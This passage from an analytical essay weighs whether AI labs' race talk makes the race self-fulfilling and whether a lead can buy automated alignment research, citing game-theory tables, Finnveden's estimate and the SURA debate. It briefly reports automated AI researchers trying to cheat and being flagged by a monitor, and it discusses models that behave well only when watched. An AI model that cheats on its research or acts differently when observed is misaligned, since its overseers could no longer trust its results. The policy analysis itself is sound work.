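Dickens wrote that he knew of nobody working directly on superintelligence who had put the argument this frankly in an official capacity. By the fall of 2026 some had come closer. *Claude's Constitution* admits that a wiser civilization would probably develop AI more cautiously, and Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. But Dickens had roadmaps in mind, and these are a document for training Claude and a personal essay.

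There is some evidence for the link between the third and fourth steps. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of seven countries, found that people who considered AI a high risk were more likely to support regulating it. This doesn't prove that a frank warning would change anyone's mind, since people who already favor regulation may be more inclined to see risks. The survey also suggests that public opinion may not be the main obstacle. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. Support for regulation was highest in China, the United States and Britain, and the first two are the countries whose participation a slowdown most needs.

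The warning could be worthwhile even if it only slightly raised the chance of an agreement. Suppose an enforceable agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe from 30 to 10 percent, and frank warnings raised the chance of an agreement from 10 to 12 percent. The overall risk would fall by 0.4 percentage points. At the toy model's rate of half a point a month, a little over three weeks of extra preparation would reduce the risk by the same amount.

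However, the warning Dickens proposes also contains the defense, since the company would be saying that it follows a dangerous plan because the world has not agreed to stop. Rivals might hear mainly that the company intends to continue. How they take the warning depends largely on whether the company says "others will race whatever we do" or "we would stop if others did".

### When a statement changes what a rival should do

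In the assurance game, a developer does better by slowing only if it puts the chance that its rival will slow above two-thirds. Suppose a leading company announces that the race is inevitable, and this lowers a developer's estimate by ten points:

| Chance that the rival slows | Value of slowing | Value of racing | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.9 to 0.8 | 3.6, then 3.2 | 2.9, then 2.8 | Slow both times |
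| Falls from 0.7 to 0.6 | 2.8, then 2.4 | 2.7, then 2.6 | Slow, then race |
| Falls from 0.5 to 0.4 | 2.0, then 1.6 | 2.5, then 2.4 | Race both times |

The announcement matters only in the middle row, but its effect there is large. If two companies each start at 0.7, both slow down and get 4. If both hear the announcement and drop to 0.6, both race and get 2, and each can then cite the other's racing as proof that the race was inevitable. With five independent rivals, a smaller drop is enough. If the chance that each one slows falls from 95 to 90 percent, the chance that all five do falls from 77 to 59 percent, below the threshold.

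The announcement won't change the choice of a committed racer, which prefers to race whatever the developer does. It may even help the developer. A developer that wrongly puts such a rival's chance of slowing at 0.7 would slow alone and get nothing. If the announcement lowered that estimate to 0.6, the developer would race and get 2. So whether the defense does harm depends largely on what the developer's rivals prefer.

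Words can also destroy confidence between rivals more easily than build it, because rivals have more reason to believe a threat to race than a promise to slow down. A company that intends to race may still promise restraint, but in the assurance game no company gains by falsely saying it will race, since that could only make its rivals more likely to race too.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies the same game to the United States and China, calling it a "trust dilemma". People who want the US to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument but say it makes the race terrible even for the likely winner. A rival might start a war to prevent its own defeat. Losing control of a system that could defeat a superpower would be a disaster for the country that built it, and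 whoever did control it could overturn democracy at home. Each country should therefore prefer that neither builds superintelligence, and should race only if it expects the other to.

One of their examples shows how much this depends on beliefs. In it, the US thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance China will build it, which the US considers equally bad. So the US builds. By the same reasoning, it would hold back if it put China's chance below 10 percent. If talk of an inevitable race raised the US estimate from 5 percent to 20, the US would start a project, which would give China a reason to start its own.

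*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. It argues that racing to build AGI is in nobody's self-interest, because racing is more dangerous than its supporters think, the winner may not dominate the losers, and cooperation offers most of the same benefits at less risk. If this is right, pessimism about rivals could be what keeps a race going. But governments act on their interests as they see them, and some may think racing serves theirs.

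In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander suspects that many people talk about an AI race without considering the assumptions behind the idea. Some countries developed electricity and the car first, but this barely changed the balance of power, and every rich country now has both. Losing an AI race would be a disaster only if AI could improve itself so fast that a short lead became permanent. In that case, Alexander argues, developers would have almost no chance to correct a misaligned system, so alignment would matter even more than winning. He complains that people are inconsistent when they treat AI as too ordinary to need alignment but still say the race is too important to lose.

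A government that reasons like this may seem committed to racing when it is only confused. Telling it that its rivals are willing to slow down will not change its mind, but convincing it that nobody knows how to control superintelligence might. This is the best argument for Dickens's warning, which could change both how much a government wants to win and what it expects others to do.

### Rivals' expectations

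For almost a decade, researchers have warned about describing AI development as a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including pressure to cut corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise argued that the "arms race" narrative was creating new risks. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) added that a race makes safety precautions less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, contributors to an essay collection published by the University of Cambridge in June 2026 warned that the framing's power lies less in its accuracy than in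 its ability to become self-fulfilling.

These are mostly arguments about what could happen, but China's actions while Americans talked about racing it help show whether it is happening. Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main AI plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading useful applications through the economy. China's latest five-year plan says only that the country will explore ways of developing general AI, and its government has not concentrated the country's computing power in one project. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

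Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, but think it may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold. In one supporting anecdote, reported by Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 said that the White House's new AI Action Plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. The plan opens with the statement that the US is in a race for global dominance in AI.

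The anecdote shows how the process could work, but one remark can't establish how far it has gone. Chinese companies also have reasons to hurry that don't depend on American speeches. The Huxiu essay argues that a chaser who slows down will never catch up, and that argument would be just as persuasive if no American had ever mentioned a race. American actions haven't always matched the rhetoric, either. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, allowing some advanced Nvidia chips into China. A government that was sure it was in a race to superintelligence would be unlikely to do this.

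The writings on this subject are also less independent than they look, because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the 2018 paper and the research behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work for much of their account of the narrative.

Premise 1 also covers American rivals, so calling the US-China race a fiction would not refute it. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls that race largely a fiction but accepts that there is a race to AGI, mostly between American companies. These companies watch each other closely. Berkowitz described quick endorsements of Amodei's call for a slower pace, which suggest that a statement can change what rivals are willing to say. If the labs had kept quiet until then because each thought it was alone in wanting to slow down, they had been too pessimistic about one another. But they may also have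 been reacting to the same alarming incidents, or to public pressure.

Holden Karnofsky doubts that the remaining rivals would respond this way. In February 2026, defending Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to reduce risk regardless of what its rivals did, he wrote that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a unilateral pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. One reader objected that a cautious company stops being cautious if it speeds up to match an incautious one. A company that expects the least careful developer to set the pace, and keeps up with it, helps bring about what it feared.

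### Staff and recruits

AI companies compete for a small pool of skilled researchers. A researcher who thinks the race will go on regardless has less reason to turn down a job at one of them. Each recruit may be right that one more person makes little difference, but if 500 people take jobs for this reason, their employers move faster and rivals have to hire more people to keep up.

There is weak evidence that a company's statements about the race affect whom it can hire. Several people who replied to Karnofsky's February post said that Anthropic employees had presented the old promise as binding, and one said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answered that such claims probably had some truth to them, but that he had seen few specific examples. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling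 with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Neither piece of evidence shows how many people would refuse to work on frontier AI if they thought the race could be stopped.

Employees can also push against the race, as those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did, and their call carried more weight because they worked for frontier companies. If Karnofsky is right that AI development would slow only slightly even without the people who share his worries, the belief that the race will continue does little harm through hiring.

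### Investors and government customers

Money can make a forecast come true more directly, because it buys chips. According to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. If the government had paid, the warning would have led to a real American project even though the Chinese one may not have existed.

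Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival" was at stake in the race to AGI and called for a trillion-dollar program to build computing and energy capacity. Soon afterward he founded a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centers. Readers convinced by his forecast could thus help pay for what he predicted. The effect must be small, though, because $1.5 billion is less than one percent of the hundreds of billions that American companies are spending on data centers.

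Companies that sell to the military have benefited as well. The data company Scale AI and the software company Palantir urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's requested AI budget rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over the same period, Scale won a deal worth $249 million and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. This is better evidence that race talk was convenient for these companies than that it was self-fulfilling, because most military uses of AI do little to bring superintelligence closer.

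Defenders can reply that investors expect AI to make money and don't need a race with China to justify funding it. Talk of a race may have added a little funding, especially from governments, but no one has separated its effect from that of expected profits.

### Regulators and political will

The evidence that the defense is self-fulfilling is strongest for regulators, because lobbyists and politicians make the argument in public. A government that believes its rivals will race doesn't want to hold back its own companies. Those companies then race because no rule stops them, and foreign governments see the race they were told to expect.

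*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that the race narrative weakens rules at home and reduces international efforts to statements of principle. Announcing a hearing on AI in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style rules. In 2024, California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. A website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's recommendations for the White House's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. *Mainframes*, an earlier study by Georgetown University's research center CSET, found that the Americans who most often used the language of competition to motivate others came from the tech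 industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

None of this proves that race talk was decisive. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, his main stated objection was that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, not that it would help China.

Karnofsky treats the lack of regulation as something companies have to work around. In his February post, he wrote that political will to slow AI enough to make it safe had fallen well short of what he and others had hoped. He expected Anthropic would simply look deluded if it paused alone to raise the alarm.

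A commenter replied that political will "is not a totally exogenous oh-well thing". The commenter accused Amodei of spending years making a pause sound unthinkable, and wanted him to say publicly that a pause was possible and desirable. On this view, a developer can't excuse itself by pointing to a lack of political will that it helped to cause.

Others defended Anthropic. Its new policy commits it to publishing reports on the risks of its models and recommending safety standards for the whole industry, and one reader argued that such steps encourage outside checks on companies. Karnofsky added that Anthropic, through its policy, truthfully told regulators that companies won't restrain themselves alone and that society "can't leave this up to the companies".

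But one of Karnofsky's own observations supports the commenter. He wrote that regulators find it much easier to require something developers already do than something none of them does. If so, when a company refuses to slow down alone because no law requires the others to slow down too, it makes such a law less likely.

Seven months later, Amodei partly did what the commenter wanted by calling for a slower pace, though he still rejected a full pause. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the idea within two days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. Several outside experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own oversight, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

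Dickens's argument requires people to believe a company that warns them about its own plan. But as a reader of Karnofsky's post pointed out, it is hard to preach veganism successfully if you eat meat. A company that calls its work frighteningly risky and carries on may only convince people that it is exaggerating.

Still, two days is a very short test, and the companies were arguing against a message that some of them had spent years spreading. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, which raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". On November 30, 2026, he and Altman called for shared limits on superintelligence. Developers have some influence over political will, but they can't create it alone, and undoing years of race talk may be harder than spreading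 it was.

### What defenders can reply

One reply to this charge is that preparing for a race is different from predicting one, and that buying fire insurance doesn't make a fire more likely. The reply works well for an outside researcher who studies how automated alignment might fail, or for an official who funds such research while negotiating a halt. It is weaker for a frontier lab, which prepares by building an automated researcher that can also speed up capabilities research. An outside rival can't easily tell this from racing. The lab could make the difference visible by letting evaluators see how it divides its computing power between alignment and capabilities research.

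Another reply is that rivals would keep racing even if companies said nothing about it, and that a developer whose rivals are committed to racing is better off knowing it, as are the governments that would have to regulate them. That is true, but the critics' charge holds if the way companies describe the race speeds it up or makes it harder to stop, even if silence would not end it. A company can also report honestly that its rivals are racing and add that it would accept a binding limit on everyone. Katzke and Futerman think such conditional commitments can work if they are credible, but doubt that any promise is strong enough when a country's survival is at stake. They would rely on checks that show each side what the other is doing.

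One reply is that automated alignment research may itself strengthen the case for slowing down. Anthropic reported that some of its automated researchers tried to cheat, and that their best method brought no significant gain on a production model. Governments can understand failures like these more easily than an abstract argument about superintelligence, and publishing them undercuts Dickens's claim that companies hide the difficulty. The attack by OpenAI's agents had a similar effect on Amodei.

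Successful demonstrations could do the opposite. The same nine Claudes far outscored two human researchers, and a politician who hears only that result may conclude that AI will soon solve alignment on its own. So the reply works only if companies publish their failures as prominently as their successes.

### Telling a self-fulfilling belief from an accurate one

Some observations would help to settle the matter:

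- **Which came first.** If China's government started concentrating computing power for superintelligence after American officials declared a race, and its planners gave those declarations as a reason, this would count in favor of the charge. Evidence of a secret project from before the declarations would count against it.
- **What skeptics do.** If developers that dismiss talk of superintelligence buy chips and train models as fast as those that expect a race, ordinary competition probably explains the pace. If they go more slowly, beliefs matter more.
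- **How rivals respond to a checkable offer.** Suppose a leading developer opened its training plans to outside evaluators and promised to stay below a limit for as long as others did. If rivals also cut back their planned training runs, their earlier speed depended on what they expected of the leader. If they sped up, the defense was right about them. Posts on social media would not count either way.
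- **Whether the belief survives when it is inconvenient.** Anthropic uses the race with China to argue for tighter limits on chip exports, and Nvidia uses it to argue for selling more chips abroad. When people draw opposite conclusions from the same claim, and each conclusion suits the speaker's business or existing views, the claim's popularity is poor evidence that it is true. A company that insisted the race was unstoppable even when this cost it a contract would be more convincing.

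## Using a lead to do automated alignment research

A developer that speeds up the race, or helps convince others that nobody can stop it, needs a large benefit to outweigh the harm. Supporters of automated alignment expect that benefit to come from the developer's lead. In their plan, the developer keeps pace with its rivals until its AI systems are almost too dangerous to improve further. It then stops making them more capable and has them work on alignment until a rival is about to catch up. If this works, superintelligence will be safer when a careful developer builds it first.

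The plan relies on AI labor because leads are short. A few hundred people can't do much new science in six months, but tens of thousands of AIs doing research day and night might.

### What a month of lead could buy

Lukas Finnveden, then at Open Philanthropy, quantified this idea in 2023. Chips and models have changed so much since then that his totals are mainly of historical interest, but his calculation still shows how a lead turns into research.

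He imagined a group of careful developers some months ahead of everyone else. The group keeps its lead as long as it leaks nothing and advances as fast as its rivals will once they reach the same level. When further progress would create a serious risk of AI taking over, the group stops all work on capabilities and uses its chips for alignment research instead.

Finnveden supposed that the group had trained its best model for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023. That would allow a model with about 11 trillion parameters. Producing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so the same chips, running at half their top speed, could produce about 20 million tokens a second. He guessed that 100 tokens would do as much for alignment as one second of a human researcher's work. The AI would produce them in ten parallel streams of ten tokens each,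 at 50 tokens a second per stream. The rest is arithmetic:

1. A stream gets through its ten tokens in a fifth of a second, so an AI researcher does five seconds of human work every second.
2. People work about 8 hours a day and chips work 24, which triples the speed to 15. In one month, an AI researcher does 15 months of human work.
3. Ten streams at 50 tokens a second use 500 tokens a second.
4. Twenty million divided by 500 is 40,000 AI researchers.

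Each month of lead is therefore worth 40,000 people working for 15 months, or 50,000 years of one person's work. Finnveden's answer was 15,000 people working for 15 months. The difference seems to come from how he counted working hours. At his unrounded rate of 23 million tokens a second, the AI does 230,000 seconds of human work every second. He divided this by 15 to find the number of researchers, but the 15 includes a factor of three for working around the clock, which is missing from the 230,000. Dividing by 5 instead gives 46,000, or 40,000 at the rounded rate.

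The correction nearly triples Finnveden's total, but his guess of 100 tokens, which he admitted he had more or less made up, matters more. If the AI needed 1,000 tokens, split into ten streams of 100, each of the 40,000 researchers would work only one and a half times as fast as a person, and a month of lead would yield 5,000 years of work instead of 50,000.

He also considered a model trained with 1,000 times as much computing power, in four months instead of twelve. Under the usual rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, each grows by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000. The developer would need enough chips to process 32 times as much data in the same time, and three times that number to finish in a third of the time. It could then use those chips to run about 100 times as many copies of the trained model, or 4 million AI researchers on the corrected figures.

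### Why the real figure could be much lower

Finnveden listed most of the problems himself. A thief who copied the model would wipe out the lead at once, and the careful group would then mainly have helped careless developers build superintelligence sooner. Selling access to a model leaks information more slowly, for example through distillation, but no company can pay for enormous training runs for long without selling anything.

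Human supervision is another limit. Suppose a company employs 500 people who can judge alignment research, and checking a result takes a tenth as long as a person would need to produce it. They can check the work of 5,000 people. The 40,000 AI researchers do as much as 600,000 people, so more than 99 percent of their output would have to wait or go unchecked. Checking could also be hard. In Finnveden's example, AI researchers might invent new programming languages and write huge programs in them, and a person might then have to decide whether one line created a security hole. Other AI systems could do the checking, but the company would need some reason to trust them too.

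A company also has to know that the AIs doing its research are safe, which is harder than making them safe. It could have a perfectly trustworthy model and still be unable to use it for anything important, because nobody could tell it apart from a model that behaves well only when watched.

In the calculation, every chip runs AI researchers, leaving none for experiments. This is a large omission, because alignment researchers spend much of their time training and testing models. If half the chips went to experiments, there would be 20,000 AI researchers instead of 40,000.

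Finnveden still called worlds that depend on automated alignment at short notice very scary, and thought a collective slowdown would be much safer. He also thought the final state of alignment might depend less on how much research people did in advance than on how willing developers were to slow down near the end. The most useful early research might be turning vague questions into well-defined problems that a great many AI systems could work on.

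### What the 2026 experiments add

In 2023, nobody could test whether AI agents could do this work. Anthropic's trials now provide a partial test. In the first trial, nine copies of Claude did a total of 45 days of work, at a cost of about $400 a day per copy. At that price, 40,000 AI researchers would cost $16 million a day, or roughly $480 million a month. The largest developers could probably afford this for as long as any lead they are likely to have.

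We can't tell from the trial whether an AI researcher does the work of 15 people. If each of the nine Claudes had, they would have done 675 days of human work, and the two people who tried the same problem would have needed about eleven months to match the Claudes' score. Anthropic stopped the human attempt after a week, so nobody knows whether the two people could have matched it in two weeks.

Finnveden measured research in hours of human labor, but hours spent on a method that fails in practice are worth very little, and the Claudes' best method failed on a production model. If only one result in ten held up on the models that matter, a month of lead would yield 5,000 years of useful work instead of 50,000, and people would still have to find out which results held up.

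The August trial, in which Claude Sonnet 5 repaired a stronger model, took 60 hours. Twelve such rounds could run back to back in a month, so even a short lead leaves time for many repairs when people have good tests. They are more likely to run out of time looking for failures that none of their tests cover.

Cheating would take more work to investigate at scale. Anthropic's monitor flagged roughly 40 transcripts, which a few people could read in a day. If 40,000 AI researchers each produced one transcript a day and cheated at the same 2.4 percent rate, the monitor would flag 960 a day. Someone would have to work out which results each attempt had affected, and the attempts the monitor missed would do the most damage.

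The experiments therefore support the part of Finnveden's estimate that looked boldest in 2023, that AI could do alignment research at all, quickly and at a reasonable price. They support his conversion of tokens into progress much less, because Anthropic chose problems whose results could be scored.

### Plans for different amounts of political will

How much time the AI researchers get depends on who is willing to wait for them. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) arranges the possibilities by how much political will each requires. The last column below applies Finnveden's speed of 15 to Greenblatt's times.

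| Plan | Who has to be willing | Time for safety work | Human-speed work per AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Several governments, cooperating closely | 10 years | 150 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 15 to 45 years |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months | 2.5 to 11 years |
| D | A small team inside a company | No lead set aside | Depends on the team's share of the chips |

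Plan A has the world build up AI capabilities slowly and under control. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario of this kind, meant as a recommendation and not a forecast, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under Plan C, a company uses its own lead to reach a quick and possibly "janky" handoff, in which AI systems take over the work. People who make the defense usually have something like Plan C in mind. Plan D is closer to what happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which depended on computing power that the rest of the company controlled.

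Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that even Plan B allows enough time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. He doesn't think people are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with the help companies expect from AI. He concludes that the slowdown probably has to be international, because America's lead over China is nowhere near long enough.

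Much of this disagreement is about how quickly the chance of solving alignment rises with the lead time a developer spends on it, as one participant in a forum debate pointed out. If the chance rises steeply in the first few months, Plan C is a reasonable gamble. If it stays near zero for the first five years, a company that spends a six-month lead on alignment gains almost nothing, however many AI researchers it has. Nobody has measured how quickly the chance rises. More AI labor shortens the time needed, but some steps, such as waiting for a long training run to finish or for governments to agree on a standard, don't get 15 times faster when the researchers do.

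### "Against SURA"

Scott Alexander thinks that people worried about AI have become too quick to dismiss Plan C. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) sorts the options into two plans. Plan A is a global pause, preferably lasting decades. Plan C covers most of what people could do without one, so it is broader than Greenblatt's Plan C. If the leading companies take alignment seriously, they agree among themselves to pause for as long as their joint lead over the nearest company that doesn't. They "burn the lead" on alignment research, then release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned, just before the other companies can build one.

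The length of the pause depends on how far ahead the careful companies are. One might have a six-month lead, or two might share a two-month lead. They pause just before superintelligence because the AI systems available then would be the best alignment researchers they could use. A participant in an earlier debate on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly guessed that a pause might do ten times as much good once AI could help with the research.

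Alexander opposes a view he calls SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". According to this view, careful companies should stop regardless of what their rivals do, their employees should quit, and a careful country should restrict AI even if others keep racing. Alexander supports working for a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen in time. He also thinks Plan C needs careful companies with long leads and good alignment teams. If those companies stop and their staff leave, nobody will be able to carry out the plan.

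An example with invented numbers shows when he would be right. Suppose alignment succeeds 80 percent of the time under a global pause, 40 percent under Plan C, and 10 percent if careless companies win the race. Suppose also that the chance of a global pause is 10 percent if the careful companies carry on. The overall chance of success is then 44 percent. If the careful companies quit for good and nothing else changes, it falls to 17 percent. To make up for this, their exit would have to raise the chance of a global pause from 10 to about 49 percent.

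Someone who expects less of Plan C would reach a very different answer. If Plan C succeeds only 15 percent of the time, the careful companies' exit only has to raise the chance of a global pause from 10 to about 16 percent to break even. So when people disagree about whether a company should quit, it is often because they disagree about whether automated alignment works.

Two replies came within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that Plan A may well fail and that Plan C matters as a fallback, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He is unsure how likely Plan C is to work, but respects people who think it almost hopeless. He mainly objects that Alexander treats the two plans as rivals when most of the actions in question help both. For example, a well-known researcher who quits and warns of the danger could make a treaty more likely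 and also push the remaining companies to spend more on alignment. Mowshowitz accepts that an extreme form of SURA could damage Plan C but expects, without being certain, that a reasonable amount would help it. He thinks the world as a whole should prepare for both outcomes, though not every person or group has to.

Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate as an alignment method, objects in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander attacks the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving describes a better version, in which a company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It keeps its staff and moves them to alignment and products. It invites other companies and governments to help it improve the rules of the pause. If nobody else pauses, it goes back to training.

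In the example, suppose that a one-month trial pause uses up some of the lead the company wanted for later, and lowers Plan C's chance of success from 40 to 37 percent. The trial breaks even if it raises the chance of a global pause from 10 to about 16 percent. That is much easier to reach than 49 percent, and the calculation doesn't count anything the staff discover during the month. Alexander's argument is therefore much stronger against quitting forever than against a trial.

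Irving also questions whether it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do. Such a promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies tend not to do. A company that pauses alone can define the pause around its own teams and projects. But it still has to decide whether anyone has followed it before it resumes, so his proposal doesn't avoid the difficulty entirely. Plan C has the same difficulty at a worse moment, because the company must judge when a secretive rival is about to catch up.

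Lifland would have the United States do something similar on a national scale. It would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. American development would resume only if China was determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind. The plan would use up some of America's lead while AI systems are less helpful than they will be later, so someone who expects the talks to fail would rather save that time.

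### Winning a lead and then giving it up

To use a lead, a company must first win one by racing, then stop racing just when its AI is most valuable. The habits and incentives that make a company good at racing also make it harder to stop.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C is functionally the same as the cruder demand that the right side win the AI race. In both cases, he says, people conclude that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the good guys, and that they should therefore build it as fast as they can. He applies a rule he learned partly from Alexander's essays, to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that.

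Plan C could fail this test if two companies each believe they are the careful one and both double their speed to get away from the other. Neither pulls ahead, and superintelligence arrives sooner. If one already had a six-month lead, that lead shrinks to three months, because its rival now closes the same gap twice as fast. So a company that wants a longer lead has to speed up without making its rivals faster, for example by keeping its methods secret. Racing harder in public may shorten its lead by making them speed up too.

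In a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander says his first choice is a pause by everyone and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on one, but compares stopping alone to giving up nuclear weapons while one's enemies keep theirs. Pace offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government and a militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government should reward the militia once it has dealt with the cartels. The nuclear comparison leaves out the hardest part of Plan C. The company has to give up its advantage when it is worth most, much as the militia would have to give up power, whereas a country can keep its weapons indefinitely.

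Even a sincere company may not know when to stop. Carlsmith argues that safe development depends on safety progress (the ability to build more capable systems safely), risk evaluation (the ability to tell how dangerous the next step is), and capability restraint (the ability to hold back when necessary). Plan C requires a company to do well at all three within a few months. In Finnveden's model, a company that keeps pace with its rivals loses none of its lead by waiting, and its AI researchers get better every month. So until it reaches the danger point, the company always has a good reason to go a little further. If it can't locate that point precisely, it could go past it.

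A company also has to pause the right work, because it could halt its largest training run, announce a pause, and still spend most of its lead on capabilities. Anthropic delayed its main training run by at least six weeks, which resembles a small version of Plan C, but its other research continued. Lifland's group estimates that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The group expects a larger effect from Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next one. It estimates that keeping this wait in place as AI took over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months.

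Michael Dickens doubts that companies would switch to alignment research at all. AI companies already employ many human researchers and assign only a small share of them to alignment. If it will make sense to put most human-level AIs on alignment, he asks, why doesn't it make sense to put most of the people on it now? He expects companies to assign their AIs the same way they assign their staff. Because the second-placed company will be at most a few months behind, he expects the leader to keep saying that it can't spare its AIs for alignment yet, until its AI is powerful enough to kill everyone.

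Companies could reply that today's models are much less dangerous than human-level AI will be, so the right division of labor between capabilities and alignment will change. Dickens concedes that an ideally altruistic company might push capabilities now and switch at the critical time, but he sees little reason to expect this of real companies, given how they already behave. He says a company that means to put safety first later should prove it by doing so now. This demand is fair but doesn't quite settle the matter, because under Plan C, a company that moved most of its staff to alignment today might lose the lead it wanted to use for alignment later. If it waited, though, outsiders could not tell from its staffing whether it intended to switch.

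One commenter questioned whether the switch is essential. If a company always gives 5 percent of its resources to alignment, that 5 percent will accomplish more as its AIs improve, and might keep up with the problem as it gets harder. A shortage of chips may also slow capabilities research more than alignment research. In Finnveden's model, 5 percent of the AI researchers would still do the work of 30,000 people. But the other 95 percent would do the work of 570,000, so the danger would keep growing while the alignment researchers worked. The commenter agreed that pausing for a few years at about human level would improve the odds enormously, but thought a pause was unlikely.

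The length of the lead affects all of this. Suppose two companies have reached the danger point, one three months ahead of its nearest careless rival and the other twelve. Each needs a month to recognize the danger and agree to stop, and another month at the end to build what it has learned into a new model and test it.

| | Three-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Time left for research | 1 month | 10 months |
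| Human-speed work per AI researcher | 1.25 years | 12.5 years |
| Total with all the AI researchers on alignment | 50,000 years | 500,000 years |
| Total with 5 percent of them on alignment | 2,500 years | 25,000 years |
| Time left if rivals move twice as fast as expected | None | 4 months |

A lead four times as long leaves ten times as much time for research, because the two months of overhead stay the same. The company with the longer lead can also survive a serious mistake about its rivals, while the same mistake would leave the other company out of time before its AI researchers had started. But the willingness to stop matters even more than the lead. If the company with a year's lead puts only 5 percent of its AI researchers on alignment, it gets half as much alignment work done as the other company does in one month of full effort.

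The longer lead is also harder to give up. A company that uses up a year's lead lets a competitor catch up and forgoes several better models it could have sold in that time. The company with three months gives up less, but it will be under more pressure to accept a doubtful result. In a scenario posted on LessWrong, Anthropic is in this position. Three weeks into a crisis, 40 percent of the company is working on a misaligned model. Several fixes fail, the lead is down to one month, and everyone is eager to patch up and release one of the versions whose test results were inconclusive. It would be hard to persuade people in such a company that another month of research won't be enough.

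Today's leading companies are much closer to the three-month case. Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level, so either would have almost no lead to use for alignment research unless the other stopped too.

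## Whether "someone else would do it" can justify the risk

Suppose a lab honestly estimates its effect on the world and finds that taking part reduces the risk of catastrophe. In the toy model of counterfactual impact, a developer lowered that risk from 30 percent to 28.25 percent. The lab can truthfully say that the world is safer with it than without it. But by its own estimate, the system it is building has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if the lab finishes first.

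"Someone else would do it" can serve as three defenses of taking the risk. A person who offers it as a justification claims that the act was right, as a surgeon can after cutting open a patient who asked for the operation. A person who offers it as an excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies being to blame, as a pharmacist can after handing out poison that the factory had labeled as aspirin. A person who defends the act as a lesser evil claims that it was right in the circumstances but accepts that it leaves duties behind. A captain who throws one merchant's cargo overboard to save a ship in a storm does the right thing, but the merchant still has a claim on everyone whose goods survived.

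### George and the weapons laboratory

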